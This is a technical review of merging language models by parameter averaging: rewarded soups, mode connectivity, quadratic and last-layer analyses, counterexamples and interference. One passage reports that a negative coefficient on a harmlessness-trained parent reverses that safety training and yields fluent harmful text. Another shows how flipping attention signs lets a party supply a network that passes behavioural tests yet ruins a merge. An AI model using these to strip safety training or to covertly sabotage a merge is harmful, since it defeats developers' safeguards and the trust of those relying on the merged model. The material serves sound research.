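Rame and colleagues conclude that averaging compares best with direct training when the rewards are similar, and they expect it to do worse when the rewards are fully opposed. Engineers can tolerate this restriction because averaging takes fewer training runs. Two runs produced a range of trade-offs, and direct training needed many more to match their average reward across all possible preference weights. The restriction matters more for the merger proposal, which is meant to settle conflicts.

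### Later comparisons with joint training

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) chose conflicting preferences. They trained six models from a 7-billion-parameter model, one for each side of three opposing pairs: writing for a schoolchild or a PhD student, being brief or thorough, and being friendly or unfriendly. Picking one preference from each pair gives eight combinations, and for each the researchers averaged the parameters of the three matching models. They compared these averages with a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the user's preferences stated in the prompt and the average of the three matching rewards as its reward.

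GPT-4 preferred the averaged models in 53% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, while human judges preferred the jointly trained network in 56%. The human judgements are more independent, because the reward models had learned from GPT-4's. However, averaging reduced the training needed to add preferences. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, they needed to train only two new models to average, but had to retrain the joint network on 16 combinations of preferences. GPT-4 then preferred the averaged models in 59% of comparisons.

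The experiment showed that averaging can combine one person's wishes for brevity and friendliness. It never averaged models trained for opposing preferences, so it did not test what happens when one party wants brief answers and another wants thorough ones, which is the kind of dispute a merger would have to settle.

Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, compared averaging with direct training on three tasks, each with three equally weighted rewards. They also tested an intermediate method that trains the parents for a few steps, averages them, restarts every parent from the average and repeats. The figures below are mean rewards.

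| Task | Direct training | One average at the end | Repeated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing small molecules | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| Designing DNA sequences | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 0.539 | 0.561 | 0.573 |

The molecule and DNA figures cover only each model's best outputs, those that none of its other outputs beat on all three rewards, so they do not describe the whole policy. For the summaries, Ghari and colleagues tried seven sets of mixing coefficients and kept the averaged model with the highest reward, which gave averaging an advantage. Even so, the averaged model beat the directly trained policy on each of the three summary rewards, so that policy was not on the Pareto front. A merged model can therefore match a directly trained policy without reaching the front.

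Repeated averaging links the other two methods. Let Lᵢ be the loss for reward i, which training tries to reduce, and let η be the size of a training step. If every parent takes one step from the same parameters θ and the results are averaged with the preference weights, then

$$\sum_i w_i\big(\theta-\eta\nabla L_i(\theta)\big)=\theta-\eta\,\nabla\sum_i w_iL_i(\theta).$$

The right-hand side is one step of training on the weighted sum of the losses. Averaging after every step is therefore the same as direct training, at least for plain gradient steps. Averaging once at the end gives a rewarded soup. Any difference between the two results comes from the steps the parents take separately. In these experiments the best results came from averaging at intermediate intervals, every 4 steps out of 100 for the molecules, every 8 out of 200 for the DNA and every 40 out of 160 for the summaries.

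Averaging can also fail. *LEMUR* (2026) describes a test on a simulated running robot with two artificial teachers. One teacher weighted the robot's two objectives 0.6 and 0.4, and the other weighted them 0.4 and 0.6. The experimenters trained one policy on each teacher's preferences, starting both from the same initial parameters. Every average of the two policies scored poorly, including the equal one, so similar preferences and a shared starting point were not enough to make averaging work. In Rame and colleagues' humanoid experiment, where averaging did well, fine-tuning started from a policy that had already been trained on running for 500 million steps.

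### Retracing a front between two trained models

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained larger models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, to solve competitive programming problems. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test whose input was shorter than a set limit, and 0 otherwise. The limits ranged from 100 to a million, and another version of the reward used all the tests. With a low limit, a slow program can still earn the reward, because its slowness hardly shows on small inputs.

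Each limit had its own training run. On problems near the edge of their ability, the models from different runs solved about the same share but failed in different ways. Models with loose tests wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, while those with strict tests wrote more that gave wrong answers. The runs lay along a narrow curve on a graph with one kind of failure on each axis. Some of the slow programs also contained bugs that the time limit had hidden, but the curve kept its shape after Zheng and colleagues reclassified those programs.

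Zheng and colleagues then averaged the parameters of a model trained with loose tests and a model trained with strict tests, using different mixing coefficients. The averaged models fell along the same curve that had otherwise taken a series of training runs to produce. This happened when the models only reasoned before answering, when they could run Python code as they reasoned, and when they worked in a computer terminal.

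The curve also continued beyond the two trained models. Coefficients of 1.5 for the strict model and −0.5 for the loose one give a network past the strict model on the same line. It ran out of time even less often and gave wrong answers even more often, while the share of problems solved hardly changed. Further out, the models began to use up their token allowance before finishing an answer, and the share of problems solved fell. With coefficients of 2 and −1, correct programs ran on average 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on the 141 problems that both networks solved.

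A negative mixing coefficient has no counterpart in a voluntary merger, because the conditions that make the weights in Harsanyi's theorem positive rule out a successor that works against one of its founders. An engineer can use a negative coefficient because the loosely tested model has no stake in the outcome and serves only as an example of what to avoid.

The programming results are strong evidence that averaged models can trace the same curve as separately trained ones, but they do not test whether λ matches w. The intermediate training runs differed in how strict their tests were. Training on a weighted sum of the loosest and strictest rewards would have given partial credit to programs that passed only the small tests, and none of the runs on the curve did that.

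The share of problems solved stayed nearly constant, but which problems the networks solved changed considerably with the coefficient. The networks solved 24% of the hard problems at every coefficient tried, including the negative ones, and 28.5% at none. They solved the remaining 47% at some coefficients but not others. Two parties who compared only the total would therefore see no difference between networks that solve quite different problems.

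### Averages that beat both parents

In Rame and colleagues' image-generation experiment, averages that gave the second parent's parameters a weight of 10% or 20% beat the first parent on both rewards. A parent at the end of a fixed front has the highest achievable score on its own reward, so the first parent cannot have been there. Its training had left room for improvement, and averaging the parameters achieved some of that improvement.

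The argument needs adjusting when training includes a KL penalty. An ideal parent then maximises reward minus the penalty, so an average might earn more reward just by moving further from the reference model. The argument also fails for any measure that neither parent was trained to maximise, because it can peak partway along a front. In the toy case, a judge who cared only about reply C would prefer the compromise to both parents, even if both were ideal.

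This second exception affects the best-known recent example. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) averaged published language models with their versions from before they were trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful replies. The table shows straight-line averages of the two versions of Google's Gemma-3 12B. Calibration error is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, so lower is better.

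| Share of the later version | Knowledge questions | Calibration error on those questions | Following instructions | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| 0.2 | 44.0% | 0.13 | 26.4% | 26.2% |
| 0.4 | 44.2% | 0.22 | 41.4% | 39.1% |
| 0.6 | 43.8% | 0.31 | 49.2% | 47.2% |
| 0.8 | 42.2% | 0.40 | 67.7% | 51.9% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% |

On knowledge questions, the averages in the middle of the table beat both versions. The equal average of Gemma-3 27B also did so, scoring 51.6%, compared with 49.4% before the later training and 47.8% after it. Hu and colleagues offer no formal theory to explain this. Neither version's training aimed at accuracy on these questions, so the later training may have gone past the point where accuracy was highest.

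Other columns show losses alongside this gain. A lottery that used each version half the time would follow 48.2% of the instructions, while the equal average followed 46.4%. The gap was wider for Qwen2.5 7B on hard mathematics, where a lottery would score 35.8% and the equal average scored 29.0%. If these measures were rewards, both results would violate the first hypothesis.

The largest loss was in safety, which someone who chose the merge for its accuracy might never notice. On a test of avoiding toxic text, Gemma-3 12B scored 43.2 before the later training and 86.4 after it. A merge with a 90% share of the later version scored 58.2, whereas a lottery between the two versions with the same shares would have averaged about 82.

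Extrapolating past the later version also damaged these models much sooner than it damaged the programming models. With coefficients of 1.5 for the later version and −0.5 for the earlier one, the score on hard mathematics fell from 55.8% to 33.9%. With coefficients of 2 and −1, it fell to 0.6%.

In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) studied a case with no trade-off. They trained 100 image classifiers for the same goal from different random starting points and arranged them in pairs. In each pair, they reordered one network's neurons to line up with the other's, which leaves its outputs unchanged, and then averaged the two networks' parameters. In networks 16 times the standard width, an average weighted 90% to one network and 10% to the other was 0.18 percentage points more accurate than the network with the 90% weight. Accuracy fell again as the weights approached equal shares.

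The gain is small but consistent, and trade-offs between goals cannot explain it because the front covers only one goal. Kiss and colleagues also showed that the gain depended on moving towards another trained network, rather than on any small disturbance. Moving the same distance in a random direction brought no improvement, and neither did moving towards an altered copy of the other network, in which they had reversed about half of the parameter differences at random.

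One candidate explanation is that each parent's parameters contain some random error, because it learned from a limited number of examples, and that averaging cancels part of the error. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) works this out for networks that respond linearly to small changes in their parameters. Suppose each parent learns from n examples, its error has variance σ²/n, and the two parents' errors have correlation ρ. The average then has an error variance of

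$$\big[\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2+2\lambda(1-\lambda)\rho\big]\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If the parents' errors are independent, giving the second parent a share of 0.1 removes 18% of the variance, and equal shares remove half. Averaging removes none of it if the errors are identical. When the parents have different goals, averaging also moves each parent towards the other's goal, which makes it worse at its own. The average therefore beats a parent only if the reduction in error outweighs this loss. This fits Rame and colleagues' finding that averaging does best when the rewards are similar, since the loss is then small.

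In the same calculation, a network trained jointly on all 2n examples has exactly the same error variance as the equal average. Cancelling errors can therefore explain why an average beats its parents, but it gives averaging no advantage over direct training on the same amount of data. But a soup of two parents uses two training runs, and experimenters often compare it with a directly trained policy that had only one.

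Two agents that maximise their utility functions perfectly would have no training errors to cancel, so this part of the gain would not carry over to the merger that Dai described. Cancelling errors can also hide a bad compromise, because the averaged model may balance the rewards poorly but make up the loss by having less error. A fairer test would train two policies on the same summed reward, with different random seeds, and average those as well. Both sides would then have the same training budget and the same chance to cancel errors, and any remaining difference would come from whether the rewards were added before training or the parameters were averaged after it.

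## When averaged parameters match a summed reward

In two idealised cases, averaging the parent models' parameters gives exactly the policy that maximises the summed reward. In one, both rewards fall at the same rate as the parameters move away from their best values. In the other, the parents differ only in the last layer of the network. Real parent models fit neither case exactly, and for some pairs of networks, any roughly equal average of their parameters is useless.

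### Linear mode connectivity

The term comes from an experiment on networks that all had the same goal. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) made two copies of an untrained image classifier and trained them on the same pictures in different random orders. They measured the error of 30 networks spaced along the straight line between the two trained networks. The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the two ends. They counted a pair as linearly connected if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

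Only the smallest network, which classified handwritten digits, passed the test. For the others, the error rose to the level of random guessing partway along the line between the two copies, even though the copies had started from identical random parameters and both had become accurate. This rise disappeared when the copies shared the early part of their training and separated afterwards. Sharing the first 1.5% to 3% was enough for two small networks, while two larger ones needed 16% to 20%. Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues gave the copies of the small networks a full-length training run after the split, and the result did not change. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reproduces the finding.

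Pretraining gives networks a long shared start. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned pairs of networks from one pretrained image model and found no barrier between them. Pairs trained from random parameters had clear barriers, even when both networks began from the same random parameters. The fine-tuned pairs also computed similar features. On chest X-rays, a similarity score for one early layer was 0.82 for two fine-tuned networks and 0.009 for two trained from scratch.

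These results may explain why averaging worked for Rame and colleagues' pretrained humanoid but failed for the running robot in *LEMUR*, whose two policies shared only their initial parameters.

A shared start matters because many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change a network's outputs. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a network with L hidden layers of n neurons each has (n!)^L equivalent orderings. If two networks are trained from different starting points, the fifth neuron in one may have the same function as the eightieth in the other, and averaging the two fifth neurons then blends unrelated functions. Copies of the same pretrained network start with the same function for each neuron, and fine-tuning usually changes the parameters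 too little to disturb this.

Engineers can sometimes restore the connection afterwards. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) reorders one network's neurons to match the other's, which Kiss and colleagues also did before averaging their classifiers. In 2023 Rame and colleagues judged such methods moderately successful. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li, 2026) trained a wider set of behaviour-preserving changes for both networks at once and brought the barrier close to zero for medium-sized language models.

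Starting from the same pretrained model does not guarantee a connection either. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports that the barrier between fine-tuned language models grew as training continued. The barrier stayed moderate even for heavily overfitted models, probably because they used low-rank adapters, small trainable additions that limit how far a network can change. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) found a sharp barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same base, one with DPO and the other with a method called RIFT. The measure penalised long answers, which the DPO model tended to write, but the paper concludes that averaging destroyed the solution even after allowing for length.

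Standard definitions of connectivity can mislead when the parents have different goals. Song and Zheng measure the barrier from the worse of the two parents. If one parent earns 10 on a reward and the other earns 0, an averaged network that earns 0 has no barrier by their measure, even though it has lost everything the first parent learned. Rame and colleagues compare the averaged network with a lottery between the parents, so this network would fail their test.

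Distance limits how far an average can fall below the lottery. If the slope of a reward changes by at most K for each unit of distance in parameter space, a standard result that Song and Zheng give for losses implies that

$$R\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right)\;\ge\;\tfrac12R(\theta_1)+\tfrac12R(\theta_2)-\tfrac{K}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2.$$

Halving the distance between the parents cuts the largest possible shortfall to a quarter. But this bound applies only when the average is compared with the lottery, and comparing the average with the best policy for the summed reward requires more assumptions.

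### Two quadratic rewards

Near its peak, a smooth reward looks like an upside-down bowl. Rame and colleagues therefore analyse rewards of the form

$$R_i(\theta)=R_i(\theta_i)-\eta_i\,\lVert\theta-\theta_i\rVert^2,$$

where parent i has reached the peak of its own reward at θᵢ, and the curvature ηᵢ sets how fast the reward falls as the parameters move away. The summed reward is then also an upside-down bowl. Setting its slope to zero gives its peak:

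$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i w_i\eta_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i\eta_i}.$$

This is a weighted average of the parents, where each parent's coefficient is proportional to preference weight times curvature. If the curvatures are equal, they cancel, and averaging with λ = w is exactly optimal.

If the second reward has four times the curvature of the first and the preference weights are equal, the best coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8. Equal coefficients would give the network that is best for preference weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The choice of units can cause this mismatch, because multiplying a reward by ten multiplies its curvature by ten without moving its peak. Without a KL penalty, this rescaling would leave the parents and their average with λ = w unchanged, but it would move the peak of the summed reward.

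In a real network, a reward may be sensitive to some parameters and barely affected by others. Take a network with two parameters, x and y. The first reward peaks at (0, 0) and the second at (1, 1). Their losses, meaning how far each reward is below its peak, are

$$\ell_1=x^2+9y^2,\qquad \ell_2=9(x-1)^2+(y-1)^2.$$

With equal preference weights, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Parameters | First loss | Second loss | Mean loss |
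|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | (0, 0) | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Second parent | (1, 1) | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Fair lottery between the parents | either | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Equal average | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Best compromise | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first reward depends mostly on y and the second mostly on x, so the best compromise, (0.9, 0.1), takes y mainly from the first parent and x mainly from the second. No average of the two parents can reach that point, because every average has x equal to y. The equal average is the best of them, and its loss is almost three times that of the best compromise.

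Rame and colleagues trace the problem to using one mixing coefficient for all parameters. In this example, giving the second parent a share of 0.9 for x and 0.1 for y would eliminate the problem. They suggest setting a separate coefficient for each parameter with Fisher information, which approximates the curvature in each direction but is difficult to compute for networks with billions of parameters.

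They also prove a limit on how much the best average can miss. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures for any parameter, and suppose that each parent has a loss of Δ on the other's reward. If the two preference weights are w and 1 − w, the gap between the best average and the best network is at most

$$\frac{w^2(1-w)^2(M-1)^2}{w(1-w)(M-1)^2+M}\,\Delta.$$

Here M is 9 and Δ is 10, so the limit is 1.6. The actual gap, 2.5 − 0.9, is also 1.6, so this example is the worst possible case for that ratio. If Δ stays at 10, the equal average always has a mean loss of 2.5, while the best compromise in the worst case would have a loss of 2.2 if M were 2 and 0.1 if M were 100.

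The lottery's loss stays at 5 throughout. When rewards are quadratic, an equal average of the networks' parameters always has half the lottery's loss, whether the averaged network is the best possible one or far from it. Averages should therefore be expected to beat the lottery near the top of any smooth reward, as Rame and colleagues' did, and this is weak evidence that an average has found the best compromise.

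Rame and colleagues give two reasons to expect worse results from opposed rewards: the parents may end up further apart, and the curvatures may differ more. In the quadratic model, distance matters only when the curvatures differ, and the gap then grows in proportion to Δ. With equal curvatures, the average is optimal however far apart the parents are. Greater distance also takes real networks out of the region where a quadratic is a good approximation.

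One reason to expect similar curvatures is that every parent maximises its reward minus the same KL penalty. If β is large, most of the curvature comes from the penalty, so the objectives curve almost equally and λ = w is nearly optimal. With a weaker penalty, differences between the rewards matter more. Lightly fine-tuned parents should therefore merge better than heavily trained ones, even when both pairs are linearly connected.

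*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) extends the analysis to rewards that are not exactly quadratic but whose curvature stays within fixed limits around the parent models. The paper averages a model trained to generate adversarial motion with one trained to generate realistic motion. It relies on their shared pretrained starting point to keep them close together, because a network can meet the curvature condition only in a local region.

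### Parents that differ only in the last layer

A language model's last layer multiplies h, the list of numerical features that earlier layers computed from the text so far, by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. The model then exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities, so each score equals the token's log-probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens.

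If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, both parents compute the same h. Averaging their matrices then averages their scores:

$$\big(\lambda W_1+(1-\lambda)W_2\big)h=\lambda\,W_1h+(1-\lambda)\,W_2h.$$

Averaging scores is the same as averaging log-probabilities and rescaling. Shi and colleagues point out that, in this case, parameter averaging therefore gives the same result as multi-objective decoding. When λ = w, a single merged network can replace running all the parents and combining their outputs.

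The averaged network also has the weaknesses of decoding. It matches the product for each next token, not for the whole reply, so in the "Yes" and "Perhaps" example it would miss the compromise, as the token-by-token product did. Errors in the parents' small probabilities carry over too. A parent that can change only its last layer may also be unable to reach its own ideal policy, because training on its reward never adjusted the features that layer uses.

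When fine-tuning changes earlier layers, the equality becomes an approximation. Rame and colleagues show that the averaged network's output is close to the average of the parents' outputs when the parents are close together, with an error that shrinks as the square of the distance between them. But the argument applies both to probabilities, whose average is a lottery over the next token, and to log-probabilities, whose average gives the product. The difference between the lottery and the product also shrinks as the square of the distance, so it can be as small as the approximation error. Closeness alone therefore can't establish whether an averaged network behaves like a lottery or like the product, and only the product can find compromises.

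### Spectral Souping

*Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) uses the last layer to build a theory of merging for whole replies, based on Q-values. The Q-value, Q, of a possible next token is the reward still to come, minus the penalty on later tokens, if the model picks that token and the ideal policy writes the rest. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by exp(Q/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

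The theory has two assumptions:

1. Any reward for adding a token is a weighted sum of the features that the reference model computes for the resulting text.
2. Only the most recent L tokens affect what comes next, for some fixed L, as in a model that can read only a limited stretch of text.

From these, Chow and colleagues conclude that the Q-values for every reward are also weighted sums of the reference model's features. Each ideal parent then needs to differ from the reference model only in its last layer, where combining parameters is the same as combining scores.

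The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. Rewards and Q-values are both functions of the text so far and the next token, so if the features can express every such function, they can express Q-values too. A model with a few thousand features cannot do this exactly for the huge number of possible texts, so the assumption can only be approximately true.

The combined policy adds up the parents' Q-values with coefficients λ_k, which may be negative and need not add up to one, and divides by a constant β′ that is at least β times the sum of their absolute values. Let ν_k be the list of numbers that turns the features into parent k's Q-values, let ρ_k do the same for its reward, and let ν_w belong to the policy that is ideal for the summed reward. In simplified form, the theorem limits the loss in reward minus penalty to

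$$A\,\Big\lVert \nu_w-\tfrac{\beta}{\beta'}\sum_k\lambda_k\nu_k\Big\rVert
+B\,\Big\lVert\sum_k\Big(w_k-\tfrac{|\lambda_k|}{\sum_j|\lambda_j|}\Big)\rho_k\Big\rVert+C.$$

A and B depend on the size of the features, and B sums those sizes over the whole reply. C is zero unless some coefficient is negative. The first term is the error in the combined Q-values. With enough varied parents, this error can fall to zero, and the combined policy then matches the ideal one exactly.

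The second term can be nonzero even then, because it is zero only when the coefficients are in the right proportions to the preference weights. The weighted sum of the parents' Q-values is too high wherever the parents conflict, as in Hunt and colleagues' tasks. Coefficients that correct for this may differ from w, so removing the first error can create the second. If the correction needs a negative coefficient, C is also positive.

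Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not shrink to zero. Some of what remains is an artefact of scoring the combined policy with a penalty of strength β′/Σ|λ_k|. This penalty is never weaker than β and may be stronger, so even an exact copy of the ideal policy can appear to lose something, and the remaining terms don't prove a real loss. But the theorem also doesn't support the introduction's claim of performance "arbitrarily close" to that of a policy trained for the user.

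With only a few parents, the first term may not vanish either. In the "Yes" and "Perhaps" example, both parents have Q-values of 0.43 for "Yes" and 0.28 for "Perhaps", while the summed reward has Q-values of 0 and 0.28. With β′ equal to β, the coefficients would have to add up to −1.8 to get the first token right, and to 1 to get the choice between responses 3 and 4 right. No pair of coefficients does both, so the combination would need other parents.

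The experiments depart from the theory because Chow and colleagues put low-rank adapters in every layer, not just the last. They trained between 15 and 32 parents for each of three tasks, using Google's Gemma 3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of five new simulated users, they learned the coefficients from that user's feedback and used them to combine the parents' scores for each token. On average, the combination reached 83% of the performance of a policy trained for that user when answering general prompts, 88% when writing prompts for an image generator, and 72% when coaching people about sleep.

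Combining the parents' outputs also beat parameter averaging on all three tasks, even after Chow and colleagues had tuned the averaging coefficients. The two methods could have produced the same policies if the parents had differed only in the last layer. The results suggest that combining outputs stops being equivalent to parameter averaging when training changes the whole network. Its performance fell sharply with fewer than 7 parents for general prompts, 5 for image prompts and 13 for sleep coaching.

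### A best policy that no average can reach

Shi and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that for some networks, rewards and preference weights, no mixing coefficients make the averaged network the best policy for the summed reward. Such cases exist for the usual KL penalty, for every penalty that is not a barrier, and for any smooth, strongly convex barrier that meets a technical condition.

The proof for the KL penalty uses a very small network with two layers. A prompt has three possible replies, the reference model gives them equal probability, and β is 1. Reward i is 1 for reply i and 0 for the other two. For the parameter settings in the proof, the score of reply i is aᵢbᵢ, where aᵢ is a parameter in the first layer and bᵢ is one in the second. In parent i, aᵢ and bᵢ are 1 and every other parameter is 0. Reply i therefore scores 1 and the others score 0, which produces exactly the ideal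 policy for reward i.

Averaging the three parents sets both aᵢ and bᵢ to λᵢ, so reply i gets a score of λᵢ². If the preference weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy needs scores of t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3, where t can be any constant because adding the same amount to every score has no effect. The mixing coefficients would have to be the square roots of these scores, which add up to at least √(1/3) + √(2/3), or about 1.39. Mixing coefficients must add up to 1, so no average gives the best policy.

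| Policy | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Average with λ = w | 27.2% | 30.4% | 42.4% |
| Best policy for the summed reward | 23.0% | 32.1% | 44.8% |

The averaged policy ranks the replies correctly but stays too close to the reference model, and earns about 70% of the best policy's gain in reward over that model. Its reward minus penalty is only 0.005 below the best policy's. The theorem shows that averaging is not guaranteed to be optimal, but a counterexample with such a small loss is no reason to expect averaging to do badly in practice. The counterexample is compatible with Rame and colleagues' experiments, which found close but not exact matches.

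The average is too weak because averaging shrinks the parameters in both layers, and the network multiplies the layers together. Coefficients of 0, 0.58 and 0.82, which sum to 1.39, would give the best policy exactly. The factor γ that Hamidieh and colleagues apply to log-ratios also strengthens a combination that is too weak, but there the weakness comes from how GRPO and DPO treat the scale of rewards. The shrinkage should be milder in a large pretrained network, whose parameters are far from zero before fine-tuning. Small changes to such a network have roughly proportional effects, so halving them roughly halves the effect instead of quartering it.

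Averaging is exact for a network with a single linear layer under the KL penalty, so the counterexample for that penalty had to use a different network. For most other barrier penalties, Shi and colleagues need only a single linear layer to construct a counterexample. Averaging its parameters still multiplies the parents' probabilities together, but the best policy under those penalties combines them by a different formula.

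### Networks that behave alike but average badly

Shi and colleagues also show how to ruin an averaged model without changing either parent's behaviour. Their example uses attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the others. For each token, the matrix W_Q produces a query and the matrix W_K produces a key. The model multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get an attention score.

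Flipping the signs of the query and key matrices changes every query q to −q and every key k to −k. Since (−q) · (−k) = q · k, the attention scores stay the same, and so does the network's output. But averaging the flipped network with the original, with a share of λ for the flipped one, multiplies both matrices by 1 − 2λ and the attention scores by (1 − 2λ)². With a share of 0.25, the scores fall to a quarter of their original size. With equal shares, they are all zero, and the model draws equally on every token it can attend to.

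Shi and colleagues tested this on Google's T5-large language model, with one parent trained for relevance and the other for factual accuracy. Averaging and decoding gave comparable results at first. The researchers then flipped the signs of the two matrices in the last two layers of the relevance parent, and averaging did noticeably worse than decoding. Decoding was unaffected because it uses only the parents' outputs.

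Ordinary fine-tuning from a shared model is very unlikely to flip these signs, because it changes the parameters only slightly. Someone could flip them on purpose, though, or make other changes that cancel out. *Model Unmerging* (2025) uses the fact that any invertible change to the queries can be cancelled by a matching change to the keys. It aims to let developers publish a model that works normally but that others cannot merge.

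This creates a problem of trust for two parties that plan to merge by averaging, because one could hand over a network that passes every behavioural test and still ruins the average. Dai's AIs would need to check the successor's design, as Dai proposed, as well as its parents' behaviour. The example also shows that averaging can violate the basic condition in Harsanyi's theorem, since a network and its flipped copy behave identically but their average behaves differently.

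The remedy is to merge quantities that the flip does not change. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains that a unit of attention depends on its query and key matrices only through their product. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) merges these products and then splits the result back into two matrices. This removes the ambiguity, but the split is usually inexact because the sum of two such products can be too complex for one pair of matrices of the original size to represent.

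### Negative coefficients

In another test, Shi and colleagues combined a parent trained for helpful answers with one trained for harmless answers. They raised the helpfulness coefficient from 1 to 5 and lowered the harmlessness coefficient from 0 to −4, keeping their sum at 1. With decoding, the text stayed fluent and became steadily more harmful. The harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, while the helpfulness score stayed between 7.3 and 8.7. With averaging, the model stopped producing meaningful text once the harmlessness coefficient reached −2, and in the published examples it repeated the same token over and over.

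The product rule allows negative coefficients because its derivation requires only that the preference weights add up to one. A negative weight on harmlessness is a positive weight on harm, and the harmless parent's log-ratios contain the information needed to steer toward either. Both parents also keep their learned parameters, so each still processes the text normally.

Averaging instead runs one network with parameters far from those of either parent. If the parents moved equally far from the reference model in unrelated directions, coefficients of 3 and −2 put the new network 3.6 times as far from the reference model as either parent. The quadratic approximation is unlikely to hold at that distance, and neither linear mode connectivity nor the bounds on averaging apply outside the line segment between the parents.

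Decoding also has limits, because with coefficients of 5 and −4, errors in the parents' log-probabilities can add up to nine times the size of a single error. It still worked well enough for Shi and colleagues to conclude that this method can produce unsafe behaviour without anyone training an unsafe model. Anyone who can read both parents' output probabilities can reverse the harmlessness training by changing the sign of one coefficient.

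## Interference between merged models and training to reduce it

Merging can damage what a parent has learned even when both parents share a reference model, all the coefficients are positive and nobody has tampered with either network. Engineers call this damage interference. In *Learning Not to Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) took a network that read house numbers in photographs and added to its parameters everything that seven related networks had learned about other kinds of image. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 41.0%.

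A merged model can score badly for two reasons. One is that the rewards conflict, so no policy can maximize both, not even one trained directly on their sum. The other is interference, in which the parent models' parameter changes disrupt each other even though another network would score better on both rewards. Interference has no counterpart in Dai's proposal, because adding two utility functions leaves both unchanged.

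### How one parent shifts another's outputs

A task vector is a fine-tuned model's parameters minus the reference model's, so parent i has the task vector τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_ref. Let z₁(θ) be the output scores that a network with parameters θ gives on a sample of the first parent's inputs. Adding a share α of the second parent's task vector to the first parent changes these scores as follows:

$$z_1(\theta_1+\alpha\tau_2)=z_1(\theta_1)+\alpha\,J_1(\theta_1)\,\tau_2+R(\alpha).$$

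J₁(θ₁) contains the derivative of every score with respect to every parameter, taken at the first parent. The derivative term, αJ₁(θ₁)τ₂, is how much the scores would shift if they kept changing at their initial rate. The curvature term, R(α), corrects for changes in that rate along the step. If the rate never changes faster than κ per unit of distance, R is at most κ/2 times the squared length of the step, so doubling the step can quadruple the error from ignoring R.

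Averaging does something slightly different from adding. If the first parent has a mixing coefficient of λ, the average is

$$\lambda\theta_1+(1-\lambda)\theta_2=\theta_1+(1-\lambda)(\tau_2-\tau_1).$$

Averaging two models adds part of the second parent's task vector to the first parent and removes part of the first parent's. A rewarded soup can therefore lose some of the first reward through dilution, without any interference.

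The predicted change in a model's output depends on where we take the derivative. Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and its output on some input is ab. The reference model has a = 1 and b = 0, so its output is 0. Training the first parent raises b to 2, which makes the output 2. Training the second parent, on other inputs, raises a by 0.5. Adding that change to the first parent gives 1.5 × 2 = 3, a shift of 1. The derivative at the first parent predicts this shift exactly, because the output there changes by 2 for each unit of a. The derivative at the reference model predicts no shift, because a has no effect when b is zero.

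*Watch Where You Linearize* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) found much the same thing in real networks. Hidekel and Raviv fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a pretrained model that links images with text, to classify six kinds of image, such as handwritten digits and road signs. For each of the 30 ordered pairs of copies, they added a fifth of one copy's task vector to the other and compared the actual shift in the scores with the shift predicted from the derivative. They measured agreement by the cosine between the two shifts, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

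| Where they took the derivative | Distance from the receiving network | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| The receiving network | 0 | 0.949 |
| A point in a random direction | Same as the pretrained model's | 0.945 |
| A third fine-tuned network | 1.41 times the pretrained model's | 0.349 |
| The pretrained model | Length of the receiver's task vector | 0.122 |

The prediction works almost as well with the derivative taken at a random point as far from the receiving network as the pretrained model is, so distance alone does not explain the failure at the pretrained model. The prediction fails when the derivative comes from a point that lacks the receiver's own training. Hidekel and Raviv also tracked the derivative during fine-tuning and found that it turned more than 45 degrees from its starting direction within about 20 of the 2,000 training steps. By step 50 it had stopped turning, although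 the parameters had covered only a fifth of their eventual distance. Its size hardly changed. Two parents trained from the same model can therefore, almost immediately, begin to respond to each other's updates in ways that the derivative at the starting model does not predict.

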